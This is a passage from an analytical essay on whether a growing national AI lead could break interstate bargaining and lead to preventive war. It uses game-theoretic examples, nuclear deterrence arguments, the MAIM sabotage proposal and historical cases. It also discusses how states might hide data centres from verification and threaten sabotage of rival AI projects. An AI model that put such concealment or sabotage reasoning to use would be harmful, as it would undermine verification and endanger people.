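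If both began at 70 per cent, the inspection would help, because the trailing state would otherwise be certain to refuse. With the inspection, there is a 30 per cent chance of good news and a deal. Greater clarity therefore raises the risk of conflict when the states start out fairly hopeful, and lowers it when they already expect bad news. The 63 per cent threshold depends on how much conflict would destroy. If conflict destroyed 15 per cent of the benefits, the trailing state would refuse only above about 88 per cent, and if it destroyed 20 per cent, the state would not refuse at all.

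A deal made under uncertainty can avoid a conflict without giving the trailing state what it hoped for. If the jump comes, the leader will demand better terms in the next period. The trailing state will then regret signing, but it will give way because fighting will be worth only 0.9 to it. Avoiding conflict through uncertainty therefore depends on the trailing state taking a gamble that it sometimes loses, which may not be a good basis for an agreement.

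A leader probably couldn't preserve such doubt on purpose for long. A leader with no jump coming would gain by proving it, because a less suspicious rival would ask for less up front. The trailing state could therefore take a refusal to allow inspections as a sign that the lead was about to grow. Doubt is more likely to last when neither side knows how AI will develop. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this kind of uncertainty made pausing more attractive.

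Forecasts and repeated measurements can create this danger because they show where the gap is going. Measuring only today's gap does not, since it leaves the probability of a jump unchanged. Two governments hoping to calm a race through transparency might therefore do well to agree on what the leader will do about a growing gap before agreeing on how to prove that it is growing.

Historical data on this mechanism are hard to collect. According to *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a quantitative test needs a measure of how leaders expected power to change, not just of observed power. This is a good reason to also study the mechanism in the laboratory, where an experimenter can control what each side expects.

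### Did learning more about Hitler make war likelier?

Powell's main historical example of knowledge leading to war is Britain's policy toward Germany in the 1930s. In the standard account based on private information, a state that knows what concessions would satisfy its rival always prefers making them to fighting. At first, Britain and France behaved as if they were trying to find out what would satisfy Adolf Hitler, making larger and larger concessions because they were unsure how much he wanted. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards but warned against rushing to conclusions.

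After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly sure that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister about Hitler's wish to annex land in the east: "I don't see any way of accommodating him." On Powell's reading, war became more likely as Britain learned more, which the standard account cannot easily explain.

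This reading is open to dispute because Germany was uncertain too. Hitler hoped that Britain would back down over Poland as it had over Czechoslovakia. On 25 August 1939 he ordered an attack for the next day, but cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He called the delay temporary and said he wanted to see whether he could "eliminate British intervention". On 31 August, the eve of the invasion, the chief of the army staff recorded that Hitler still expected Britain and France not to strike. Hitler could therefore have been taking a risk, and would have stopped if he had known that Britain would fight.

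The historian Gerhard Weinberg believes that Hitler would have attacked Poland anyway. Powell is unsure, and concedes that the evidence before the summer of 1940 also fits an explanation based on private information. He is more confident that Hitler would not have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known that Britain would stand firm. In November 1937 Hitler had said that Germany's relative strength would peak in 1943–45, and he preferred to put off a confrontation with the West until Germany was ready. The historian Raymond Sontag also thinks Hitler would have settled for less for a time to postpone war with Britain or France. Better information might therefore have delayed the war.

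Powell's case that certainty about British resistance would not have prevented the war rests largely on the summer of 1940. By then Britain had repeatedly refused to negotiate, and Hitler launched an air offensive and prepared an invasion because Britain was standing firm. This is good evidence that he was willing to fight a determined Britain in 1940. It is weaker evidence that he would have started a war in 1939 if he had been certain Britain would resist, because by the summer of 1940 France had fallen and Britain and Germany had already been at war for ten months.

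The case is also only loosely parallel to a growing AI lead, because Britain mainly learned what Hitler wanted, whereas the trailing state in the worked example learns that its rival is about to become much stronger. Connecting the two requires explaining why Hitler could not have made a believable promise to stop. Slantchev's *Causes of War* (2005) lists 1939 as an example of a commitment problem and notes that the Sudetenland, the mountainous region that Czechoslovakia ceded in 1938, contained the country's entire defence system. Within a year, Hitler took over the rest of the country without a fight. British leaders had seen a concession make Germany stronger and its next demand harder to resist, and they had reason to expect the same if they accepted another promise to stop.

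## Could an AI lead shift power far and fast enough to break promises?

Powell argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far and fast. A growing AI lead would cause such a shift only if it greatly increased what the leader could secure by force before the leader had time to compensate the trailing state. The trailing state would also have to lose most of its ability to punish a broken promise. A decisive strategic advantage would meet all these conditions, if AI could produce one quickly.

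Delaney describes how a state with a small AI lead might gain enough power to break its promises. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the lead could grow quickly, because better systems would help build still better ones. Delaney thinks chip production and algorithms could both improve many times over before reaching any limit. The leader could use its systems to interfere with its rival's AI projects while it built up an economic, then an industrial and eventually a military advantage, perhaps with entirely new weapons. It would then be almost certain to achieve its aims against any adversary, so outside pressure could no longer hold it to an earlier treaty.

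But a state that is certain to win may still suffer heavy losses. Delaney uses a separate term, *overwhelming strategic advantage*, for a lead that lets a state achieve its aims with negligible losses. In the earlier example, where the benefits are worth 10 in total, a leader certain to win a conflict that destroys 10 per cent of them can secure 9. It can therefore still credibly promise to leave its rival up to 1. Some room for a credible promise remains unless the leader would lose nothing by winning.

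Delaney puts the chance at about 70 per cent that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would attack or sabotage American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are Delaney's own judgements, not results from a model or survey. The 70 per cent is an estimate of what Chinese leaders will believe, which affects whether they refuse a deal. It isn't the probability that the United States would really gain such an advantage. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power, and a state could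 stop being a great power but remain independent.

In this account, no fixed threshold turns a lead into dominance, so a week's lead over China would not give the United States supremacy. If progress is slow, or if China can keep stealing and running the best American models, the gap may never become large enough for dominance, although a shortage of chips could keep China from fully using what it steals. If progress is extremely fast, China may not notice in time to react. The commitment problem is therefore most likely to cause a refusal when progress takes months or years, which is long enough for the trailing state to see the shift coming and short enough for the shift to be large.

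### The nuclear obstacle

Delaney's main reason for doubt is that nuclear weapons would be hard to neutralise, even for an early superintelligence. Fearon develops this argument in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he uses "AGI" for everything from current systems to superintelligence. Nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

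To escape this situation, a leader would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse them under realistic conditions. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also make the problem harder by using decoys, or by privately choosing its movements at random, which an AI could not predict before the orders went out.

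Cyberattacks avoid some of these difficulties, but their effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Defenders can disconnect more of their nuclear systems from outside networks and protect the remaining communications with printed tables of random codes.

A near-perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. A state could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities, hide them on the seabed, or release underwater drones near ports. American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim.

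The trailing state can take most of these countermeasures without advanced AI, so a wide technical gap need not produce an equally wide gap in what each side can do to the other. But the countermeasures do require time and attention, and Fearon's argument is strongest for a state that already has a force able to survive an attack.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He considers such powers fanciful, and argues that if analysts may assume any ability that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to try to destroy all AI research at once. Even racing to be first would be a mistake, because nobody could trust their own government with such power. This is a fair reply to unlimited speculation, but milder political manipulation is harder to dismiss. Karl Mueller lists tools for reshaping a rival's politics among the capabilities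 that enthusiasts expect from AGI. A nuclear arsenal would offer little protection against a leading state that could get its way without attacking.

In the 80000_Hours (2026) interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two scholars from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reach a conclusion close to Fearon's but take some of the threats more seriously. AI could shrink by orders of magnitude the area an attacker must search for mobile launchers. They regard cyberattacks as perhaps the most plausible route to a disarming strike, because even a short delay in the response might give the attacker time to destroy launchers and submarines. But an attacker could not test such a cyberattack on a real nuclear network without risking accidental war. The victim might also have a system like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, designed to retaliate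 even after commanders had lost contact.

### How sure would the leader have to be?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a large arsenal would not be enough. The remaining 5 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons could still do enormous damage to the United States, and a single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. They conclude that most leaders would want complete certainty before attacking.

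How sure a leader would need to be before striking depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a prize is worth 10 units and a deal gives the leader 6. A successful strike would give it all 10, while a failed one would leave it with nothing and bring retaliation that it considers as bad as losing *K* more. The strike is worth attempting if its chance of success is above (6 + *K*)/(10 + *K*). If retaliation did no further harm, any chance above 60 per cent would be enough. If the leader thought retaliation as bad as losing nine times the prize, so that *K* is 90, it would need to be more than 96 per cent sure.

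If AI made the prize ten times more valuable and the damage from retaliation stayed the same, the chance of success needed to justify the operation would fall to about 79 per cent. Confidence in nuclear deterrence therefore rests partly on the assumption that leaders won't think the prize is worth risking their cities. Even a 79 per cent chance of success would be very hard to establish for an operation that nobody could test.

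Some historical evidence supports the view that a leading state would hold back. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, and Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. But the trailing state has to decide in advance whether to rely on such restraint, and it cannot know who will be in office in the leading state when that state's advantage is greatest.

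### What retaliation would protect

If a trailing state can still retaliate, the leader has less to gain from breaking its promises. Suppose again that the leader is certain to win, but retaliation would destroy half of all the benefits. The leader could secure only 5 by fighting, so it could credibly promise to leave its rival as much as 5, compared with 1 when conflict destroyed 10 per cent. In Powell's model, the deal failed because of how much the leader could secure after the shift, and surviving nuclear forces reduce that amount.

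The leader will give the trailing state anything close to 5 only if it believes the trailing state would fight over a breach. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A government could plausibly accept that risk to prevent its own overthrow, but probably not to recover a missed payment from the leader's AI profits. The leader could also break its word in small steps, none serious enough to make a nuclear threat believable.

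Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, draw a similar line. They are unsure whether AI could neutralise nuclear arsenals. If it could not, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race could still defend its homeland but would lose much of its influence elsewhere. The United States, for instance, could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state with far better AI might also start proxy wars freely, because nuclear powers generally do not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons in them.

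A leading state's promise to respect a nuclear-armed rival's independence would remain largely enforceable, since the rival could punish an invasion. Promises to share wealth, leave the rival's allies alone or preserve the balance of power would be much harder to enforce. Trailing states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally willing to take risks for them could do little to enforce any of these promises.

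An AI lead could shift military power most clearly in territory outside the core homeland. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize land of limited importance to a nuclear rival, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also considers a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting disables American forces at the start. Once both sides have the technology, he expects it to favour defence, because attackers must cross open ground while ever better sensors track them.

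Preserving the ability to retaliate could be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect governments that fear losing their deterrent to give more people the authority to launch, or to build systems that fire automatically. Some might threaten to set off hidden stockpiles large enough to cause a nuclear winter. Such measures would make the leading state's promises easier to enforce, but would also increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Under some conditions, a trailing state might be able to keep its independence only by making itself and everyone else less safe.

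### How quickly a technical lead becomes power

In the 80000_Hours interview, Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress gives a state a usable advantage with how fast its rivals can adapt. If rivals adapt more slowly, they face "windows of vulnerability" in which their forces are exposed. This could happen because AI is advancing very fast or because their bureaucracies are slow. Rivals might also fail to notice some changes, since an American breakthrough in processing intelligence data could be nearly invisible from outside.

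Mazarr gives the main argument that such shifts will be slow. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" that arrive at different times in different fields. Even when an AI makes a useful discovery, people have to validate it and manufacturers have to build the products. Biology and strategic decisions are so complex that greater intelligence may not bring proportionate gains. Mazarr therefore doubts that any single moment would let one state impose its will on everyone else.

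Gradual progress spreads the same rise in the leader's power over more periods, so each period's shift is smaller. Uneven progress can reduce the total rise, because a leader that is far ahead in one field may gain little in another. In the original example, a single jump from 60 to 90 per cent made a deal impossible, but the trailing state could accept a jump to about 79 per cent. If weaknesses in other fields kept the leader below that level, a deal could survive even if the change came all at once.

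Even gradual progress can prevent a deal if the trailing state cares a great deal about the distant future, as the earlier calculations showed. Slow progress helps most if the trailing state uses the time to copy the leader's methods, move its weapons or protect its networks, because this reduces the total shift in power as well as delaying it.

Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would take time to put into use, because it needs factories, production lines and trained forces, and each requires thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. The greatest military advantage may go to the state that best reorganises its arms industry, rather than the one that first builds the most capable AI. Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and assumes that major economies and militaries will then need more than a few years to integrate it widely.

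None of this evidence directly measures the shift in power. Rapid improvement on tests of coding or scientific research does not establish how much more territory or influence a state could secure by force. Mazarr bases his case on reasoning about how technology spreads and on reports that Chinese experts do not yet see strategic defeat approaching. He accepts that the risks would change if AI progress crossed a single profound threshold, or if leaders came to believe it would. A trailing state might refuse a deal because of that belief even if Mazarr's forecast is correct.

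AI could also undermine a deal between states that are equally advanced. Powell shows that a large advantage from striking first has the same effect as a power shift, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack. Suppose both states are very patient and conflict would destroy 10 per cent of the benefits. Talks then break down once a state is just over 11 percentage points more likely to win if it attacks first than if its rival does. AI-assisted cyberattacks that briefly disabled a rival's forces might create an advantage of that size. But Fearon notes that both sides might be less willing to start a complex operation if each feared hidden flaws in its own systems.

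### When the deal itself changes the balance

AI progress can shift power, but so can a deal, as Finland feared in 1939. An AI deal could do this if it required the trailing state to hand over chips, close data centres or stop research.

A series of concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Fearon (1996) shows this in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, using a model in which two states divide territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. Each state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next round.

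Suppose the leader makes the proposals and *p*(*x*) is its chance of winning when it holds a share *x*. Let δ be the discount factor and *c* the one-time cost of war to the trailing state. The leader then moves from its old share *x*<sub>0</sub> to the new share *x*<sub>1</sub> that satisfies:

(1 − *p*(*x*<sub>0</sub>))/(1 − δ) − *c* = (1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>))/(1 − δ) − *c*]

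The left side is what the trailing state can expect from fighting now at the old odds. The right side is what it gets by keeping its reduced share for one period and then facing the new odds. The leader asks for just enough to make the two sides equal.

The same calculation works for computing capacity. Suppose there are 100 units in total, the leader has 60, and each side's chance of winning equals its share. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a war cost of 1, the trailing state expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from fighting. If it gives up one unit, it gets 0.39 now and a future worth 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61, for the same total of 3. It can therefore accept losing one unit each round, until it would rather surrender the rest than fight a war it would almost certainly lose.

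Fearon calls this gradual process "salami tactics". It avoids war, but it can still end with one state eliminated. Whether it does depends on how much extra resources affect the odds of winning. Suppose instead that equal shares give equal odds, and that around the middle each extra unit adds only half a percentage point to the leader's chance of winning. The concessions then stop when the leader has 70 units. At that point, the trailing state's 30 units are worth 3 over time, exactly what it could expect from fighting. For AI, the outcome depends largely on whether extra computing power brings diminishing returns or, as in Delaney's scenario, helps the leader pull even further ahead.

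A sudden change in the odds can stop the process. In the first version of the example, suppose each side's chance of winning still equals its share until the leader has 65 units. Any further transfer would close the trailing state's last site for training advanced systems and raise the leader's chance of winning to 80 per cent. If the trailing state fights before giving up the site, it can expect 2.5. If it agrees to the transfer, it gets at most 0.35 now and future prospects worth 0.9 today, so it refuses.

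This refusal need not lead to war. If war would also reduce the leader's payoff by 1, the leader expects 5.5 from fighting and 6.5 from keeping its 65 units, so it does better by dropping the demand. If the leader had the same 65 per cent chance of winning but only 50 units, it would expect just 5 from keeping them and would prefer to fight. Powell finds that a sudden jump in power leads to war when the state asking for more would rather fight than accept the current division and the states care enough about the future.

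If the state demanding concessions also sets the terms, even a small jump in power can cause war between very patient states, because that state has already left its rival with no more than it could get by fighting. If the state making the concessions sets the terms, war becomes certain only when the jump exceeds the threshold from the earlier single-jump example, which is about 11 percentage points when conflict destroys 10 per cent of the benefits.

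Chips are fairly easy to transfer in small batches, and each batch might change the odds only slightly. Stopping research is harder to divide into small steps. A pause of a few months could leave the trailing state permanently behind if the leader continued, and dismissing an experienced research team may be harder to reverse than switching off a data centre. Inspections could also change the odds sharply if they revealed where all of a state's computing capacity was and made it easier to attack.

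Even small steps do not guarantee peace. Chadefaux finds that Fearon's result depends on both states valuing the future equally (having the same discount factor), and that bargaining over sources of power can also fail when a third state is involved. Both problems could arise in AI. One government might care mainly about the next few years while the other planned for the long term, and a third country could supply chips or models to either side and change the odds the two had agreed on.

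## What if the leader can choose not to pull further ahead?

In Powell's model, neither state can stop the power shift. But when a state becomes much stronger in a short time, it has often done so by choosing to build weapons, and its rival may be able to respond before they are ready. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if a state has to choose a build-up and its rival can see the choice, the threat of preventive war deters any build-up large enough to provoke one. A commitment problem then leads to war only if there is also an information problem, meaning that the rival cannot tell whether a build-up is under way.

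This possibility is a serious objection to the five-step argument set out earlier, because the second step assumes that the gap keeps growing. If the leader can stop the gap from growing and the trailing state can check that it has stopped, clarity may prevent the commitment problem from arising.

### Investing, detecting, striking

The game has two periods. At the start, one state decides whether to invest in a build-up that would make it stronger only in the second period. Its rival then receives a signal that may reveal the investment. The rival can attack at once, which stops the build-up, or offer terms. If they remain at peace, a state that has invested bargains from a stronger position in the second period.

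In the earlier example, the leader's chance of winning a conflict over benefits worth 10 jumps from 60 to 90 per cent. Suppose now that the jump happens only if the leader spends 0.5 on a build-up, and that the trailing state proposes the terms. If the leader does not build, the trailing state offers the leader 5.4, which is what the leader could get by fighting, and keeps 4.6.

If the trailing state sees a build-up, it attacks, because it can expect 3.6 from fighting and at most 2.71 from peace. The leader then gets 5.4 from the conflict but has wasted 0.5, leaving it with 4.9. It would have had 5.4 if it had held back, so it does not build, and the states stay at peace without the leader having to promise anything about its later behaviour.

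The threat of war is believable only if the shift is large relative to the cost of war, which is also the condition under which bargaining breaks down in Powell's model. As before, the trailing state would tolerate a rise to about 79 per cent, or the full jump if conflict destroyed 30 per cent of the benefits, so the leader can openly build up to those levels. When both states can see everything, the leader makes small shifts peacefully and forgoes large ones.

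This changes if the leader can build up in secret. Suppose the trailing state sees no build-up and offers the usual terms. If the leader is secretly building, it gets 7.83 before costs instead of 5.4, and the trailing state gets 2.17 instead of 4.6. The trailing state does better to attack if it thinks the chance of a secret build-up is above about 41 per cent.

Suppose also that there are no false alarms. If the trailing state would detect a build-up at least four times in five, the leader gains nothing by attempting one. Below that level, the only stable outcome is for the leader to build some of the time and the trailing state to attack without evidence some of the time. This is because the leader would always build if the trailing state never attacked without evidence, but if the leader always built, the trailing state would always attack.

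| Chance of detecting a build-up | Leader builds | Trailing state attacks after seeing nothing | Overall risk of conflict | Risk of conflict with a leader that was not building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 per cent | 47 per cent | 74 per cent | 77 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 58 per cent | 59 per cent | 71 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 31 per cent | 65 per cent | 9 per cent |
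| 80 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the chance of detection from 20 to 70 per cent barely reduces the overall risk. It mostly spares leaders that were holding back. The risk falls much more once detection is good enough to make cheating unprofitable, and that level depends on the cost of the build-up. If that cost were only 0.1, the trailing state would need to detect about 96 per cent of build-ups.

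Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a rival that is not building up. A state that loses less by attacking will do so on weaker suspicion. If the chance of detection were 50 per cent and conflict destroyed 5 per cent of the benefits instead of 10, the risk of attacking an innocent leader would rise from 25 to 41 per cent.

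### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the US invasion of Iraq. On their account, the attacks of September 2001 made American leaders more afraid of what Iraq might do with weapons of mass destruction, and these leaders expected to lose little in a war against Iraq. They had no conclusive evidence that Iraq was rearming but could not rule it out, and in the model that uncertainty can be enough to lead to an attack. American investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

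It is less clear whether better information would have prevented the war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and by March 2003 had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway. A few months of inspections may have been too short to prove that Iraq was hiding nothing, in which case the model fits well. But if the US government wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found, the invasion is weak evidence about the effects of uncertainty.

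Iraq was also far weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. A trailing state that attacked a nuclear-armed AI leader would be taking a much greater risk than the United States took in attacking Iraq, and its threat would be harder to believe.

### What visibility could achieve

In the earlier inspection example, proof of a coming jump led to conflict because nobody could stop the jump. If the jump is the leader's choice, the leader will expect the inspection to reveal a decision to jump and the trailing state to attack in response. The leader does better not to jump, so the inspection finds nothing.

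This kind of restraint may reassure a trailing state more than a promise of good behaviour from a dominant leader, since the leader never becomes dominant. But it lasts only as long as the threat of attack. The leader may get another chance to accelerate next year, and the trailing state must still be able to detect and punish acceleration then. A series of increases in the lead, each too small to justify an attack, could gradually remove that ability.

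### Who decides to pull ahead?

In the model, the investing state is a single actor that pays for its own build-up. This fits AI poorly, at least in the United States, where private firms drive much of the growth. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that most leading AI companies are planning for an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

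A government could still stop its companies through licensing or by limiting their access to chips and electricity. But it would have to halt profitable work already under way, which is politically harder than declining to start a weapons programme. It might also find out that a company had accelerated only afterwards.

Profits from the build-up also weaken the trailing state's threat to attack. In the worked example, the trailing state offers the leader no more than the leader could get by fighting, so the leader loses only the 0.5 it spent on the build-up if it is attacked. If the build-up earned back that 0.5 before the attack, the leader would go ahead anyway. The trailing state may therefore need to combine its threat with an offer of better terms, which could restore deterrence as long as the leader valued the extra share more than the profits it gave up.

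Because civilian and military AI share much of their hardware and research, a rival may also struggle to specify what it is threatening to punish. A data centre that serves customers could also help design weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. It also predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. Even so, they might risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. The threat may therefore become believable only when little time is left to carry it out.

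The leader may have its own reasons to hold back. Roussel and colleagues use their model to calculate how high the costs must be for a moratorium to serve each state's own interests. They also describe earlier work on the race as a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer mutual restraint but each fears that the other will cheat. A leader that feared losing control of its own systems would need less of a threat to keep it from accelerating, but it would still want to know that its rival had stopped too.

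### What can a rival see?

Satellites can spot big data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that even public satellite images show the power lines of facilities with comparable electricity needs. It also argues that classified programmes have probably bought their chips through suppliers whose records investigators could trace.

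Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. They cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a determined intelligence service could presumably find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

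A state with enough money could also hide its electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to power a data centre covertly. It also reports that computing per watt multiplies by about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do about four times as much work after three years without using more power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier for a state than putting one under the sea.

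These limits matter less if a decisive lead requires the very largest facilities. A more basic difficulty, as Brundage noted, is that others cannot easily verify how a state uses its chips. The leader could accelerate without new buildings or power lines by moving chips from serving customers to AI research, or by finding a better algorithm. Monitoring inside the data centres might reveal a change of use, but the leader would have to agree to the monitoring or its rival would have to spy.

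The warning must also come early enough. In the model, the rival always gets to act before the build-up pays off. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks. A government that needed a month to confirm what it had seen and agree on a response could deter a slower recursion but not a faster one.

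### Threatening sabotage to deter the build-up

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter the build-up itself. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), states threaten to disable any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. The responses range from covert interference with a system's development to physical attacks on the infrastructure behind it. MAIM relies on acting before the dangerous system is finished, whereas mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls, relies on each nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

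In terms of Debs and Monteiro's game, MAIM lets the trailing state threaten something less damaging than war. That makes the threat easier to believe, but it also means the leader has less to lose if the threat is carried out. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try to continue.

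This objection is strong but not decisive, because a failed build-up also wastes the money spent on it. Suppose that sabotage in the worked example only returned the leader to its old position. The leader would still hold back if it expected the trailing state to detect and stop at least 80 per cent of build-ups. Detecting 90 per cent of build-ups and stopping 85 per cent of those would not be enough, since the trailing state would then stop only about 77 per cent overall. If the leader could profit from the attempt or quickly try again, the trailing state would have to stop an even larger share.

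Rehman and colleagues also doubt that either side could carry out the threat. Mazarr writes in his later essay that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI development is fragile because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They may be right that a state could delay a project without destroying hundreds of sites. But a few months' delay helps the trailing state only if it can use the time to catch up or repeat the attack.

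The critics also see no obvious threshold for attacking, and doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. Abecassis's critique for MIRI, *Refining MAIM*, argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a believable commitment to respond, and that MAIM does not currently meet these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the red line. They add that some ambiguity can be useful, since American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and rivals seem unwilling to test exactly where that line is.

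That comparison is only partly useful. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but AI systems could take over research one task at a time, and outsiders might not know when people had stopped doing the important work. Vagueness about the response may be harmless when both sides can recognise the offence, but if they cannot, the trailing state may attack too late or attack a leader that has done nothing, as in the table.

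Mazarr and his colleagues fear that this would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's progress closely and likely to misread it. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes early attacks routine. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states that cannot see each other's progress will be tempted to strike early with or without a written doctrine, and that MAIM would reduce that temptation through dialogue, verification, and sabotage that escalates in steps so that a rival can change course.

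The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but less so about whether an open threat would reduce it. Small acts of sabotage could easily fail as warnings. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether MAIM can work like nuclear deterrence when attacks are hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja say that attribution is unnecessary because sabotage stops the project whoever carried it out. That is true of an attack meant only to cause delay. But a leader that mistakes sabotage for an accident, or blames the wrong country, will not learn that it has crossed its rival's red line.

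MAIM's historical parallel has the same weakness as the Iraq case. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development, but there a much stronger state was acting against one that had no nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, a trailing state would have to threaten a stronger, nuclear-armed rival and believe that the rival would tolerate sabotage without escalating.

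The two camps also give opposite advice about protecting AI infrastructure. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its systems so nobody is tempted to strike first, and Frelinger and Mueller likewise favour resilience over limits on the pace of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, a leader that hides and protects its data centres makes an attack less attractive but also removes the threat that kept it from pulling ahead. If the trailing state instead protects its own nuclear forces, the leader gains less from a lead. So protecting what the trailing state needs to survive probably does more to make a deal possible than protecting the leader's means of growing stronger.

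### Which facts decide between the models?

Debs and Monteiro's model fits best if the leader can grow much stronger only by building new facilities. These take time to build and are visible from space, and a government could refuse to permit or power them. The trailing state would then see a buildup coming, and the leader would know that. Reliable information about the gap and the leader's construction plans could then keep the peace even if nobody trusted the leader's promises.

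Powell's model fits better if the leader can pull ahead by using existing chips differently. The leader's companies might do this before their government had made any decision, and the trailing state might learn of it too late to respond. For the trailing state, the growing lead would then be much like a shift in power that nobody chose.

Much therefore depends on how much new hardware it would take to automate AI research, how long the resulting advantage would take to mature, and what the trailing state could threaten. If the trailing state could disrupt the leader's projects and was willing to accept the consequences, a visible lead would give the leader a reason to stop. But if any serious attack risked nuclear war, the leader might reasonably expect to keep growing openly without being attacked, and knowing the size of the gap would do little to restrain it.

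## What do experiments and past cases show?

In Powell's model and in Debs and Monteiro's, decision-makers look ahead and calculate well. Experimenters can test whether people do this, and historians can study governments, which have far more at stake than experiment participants do.

### Bargaining for money in the laboratory

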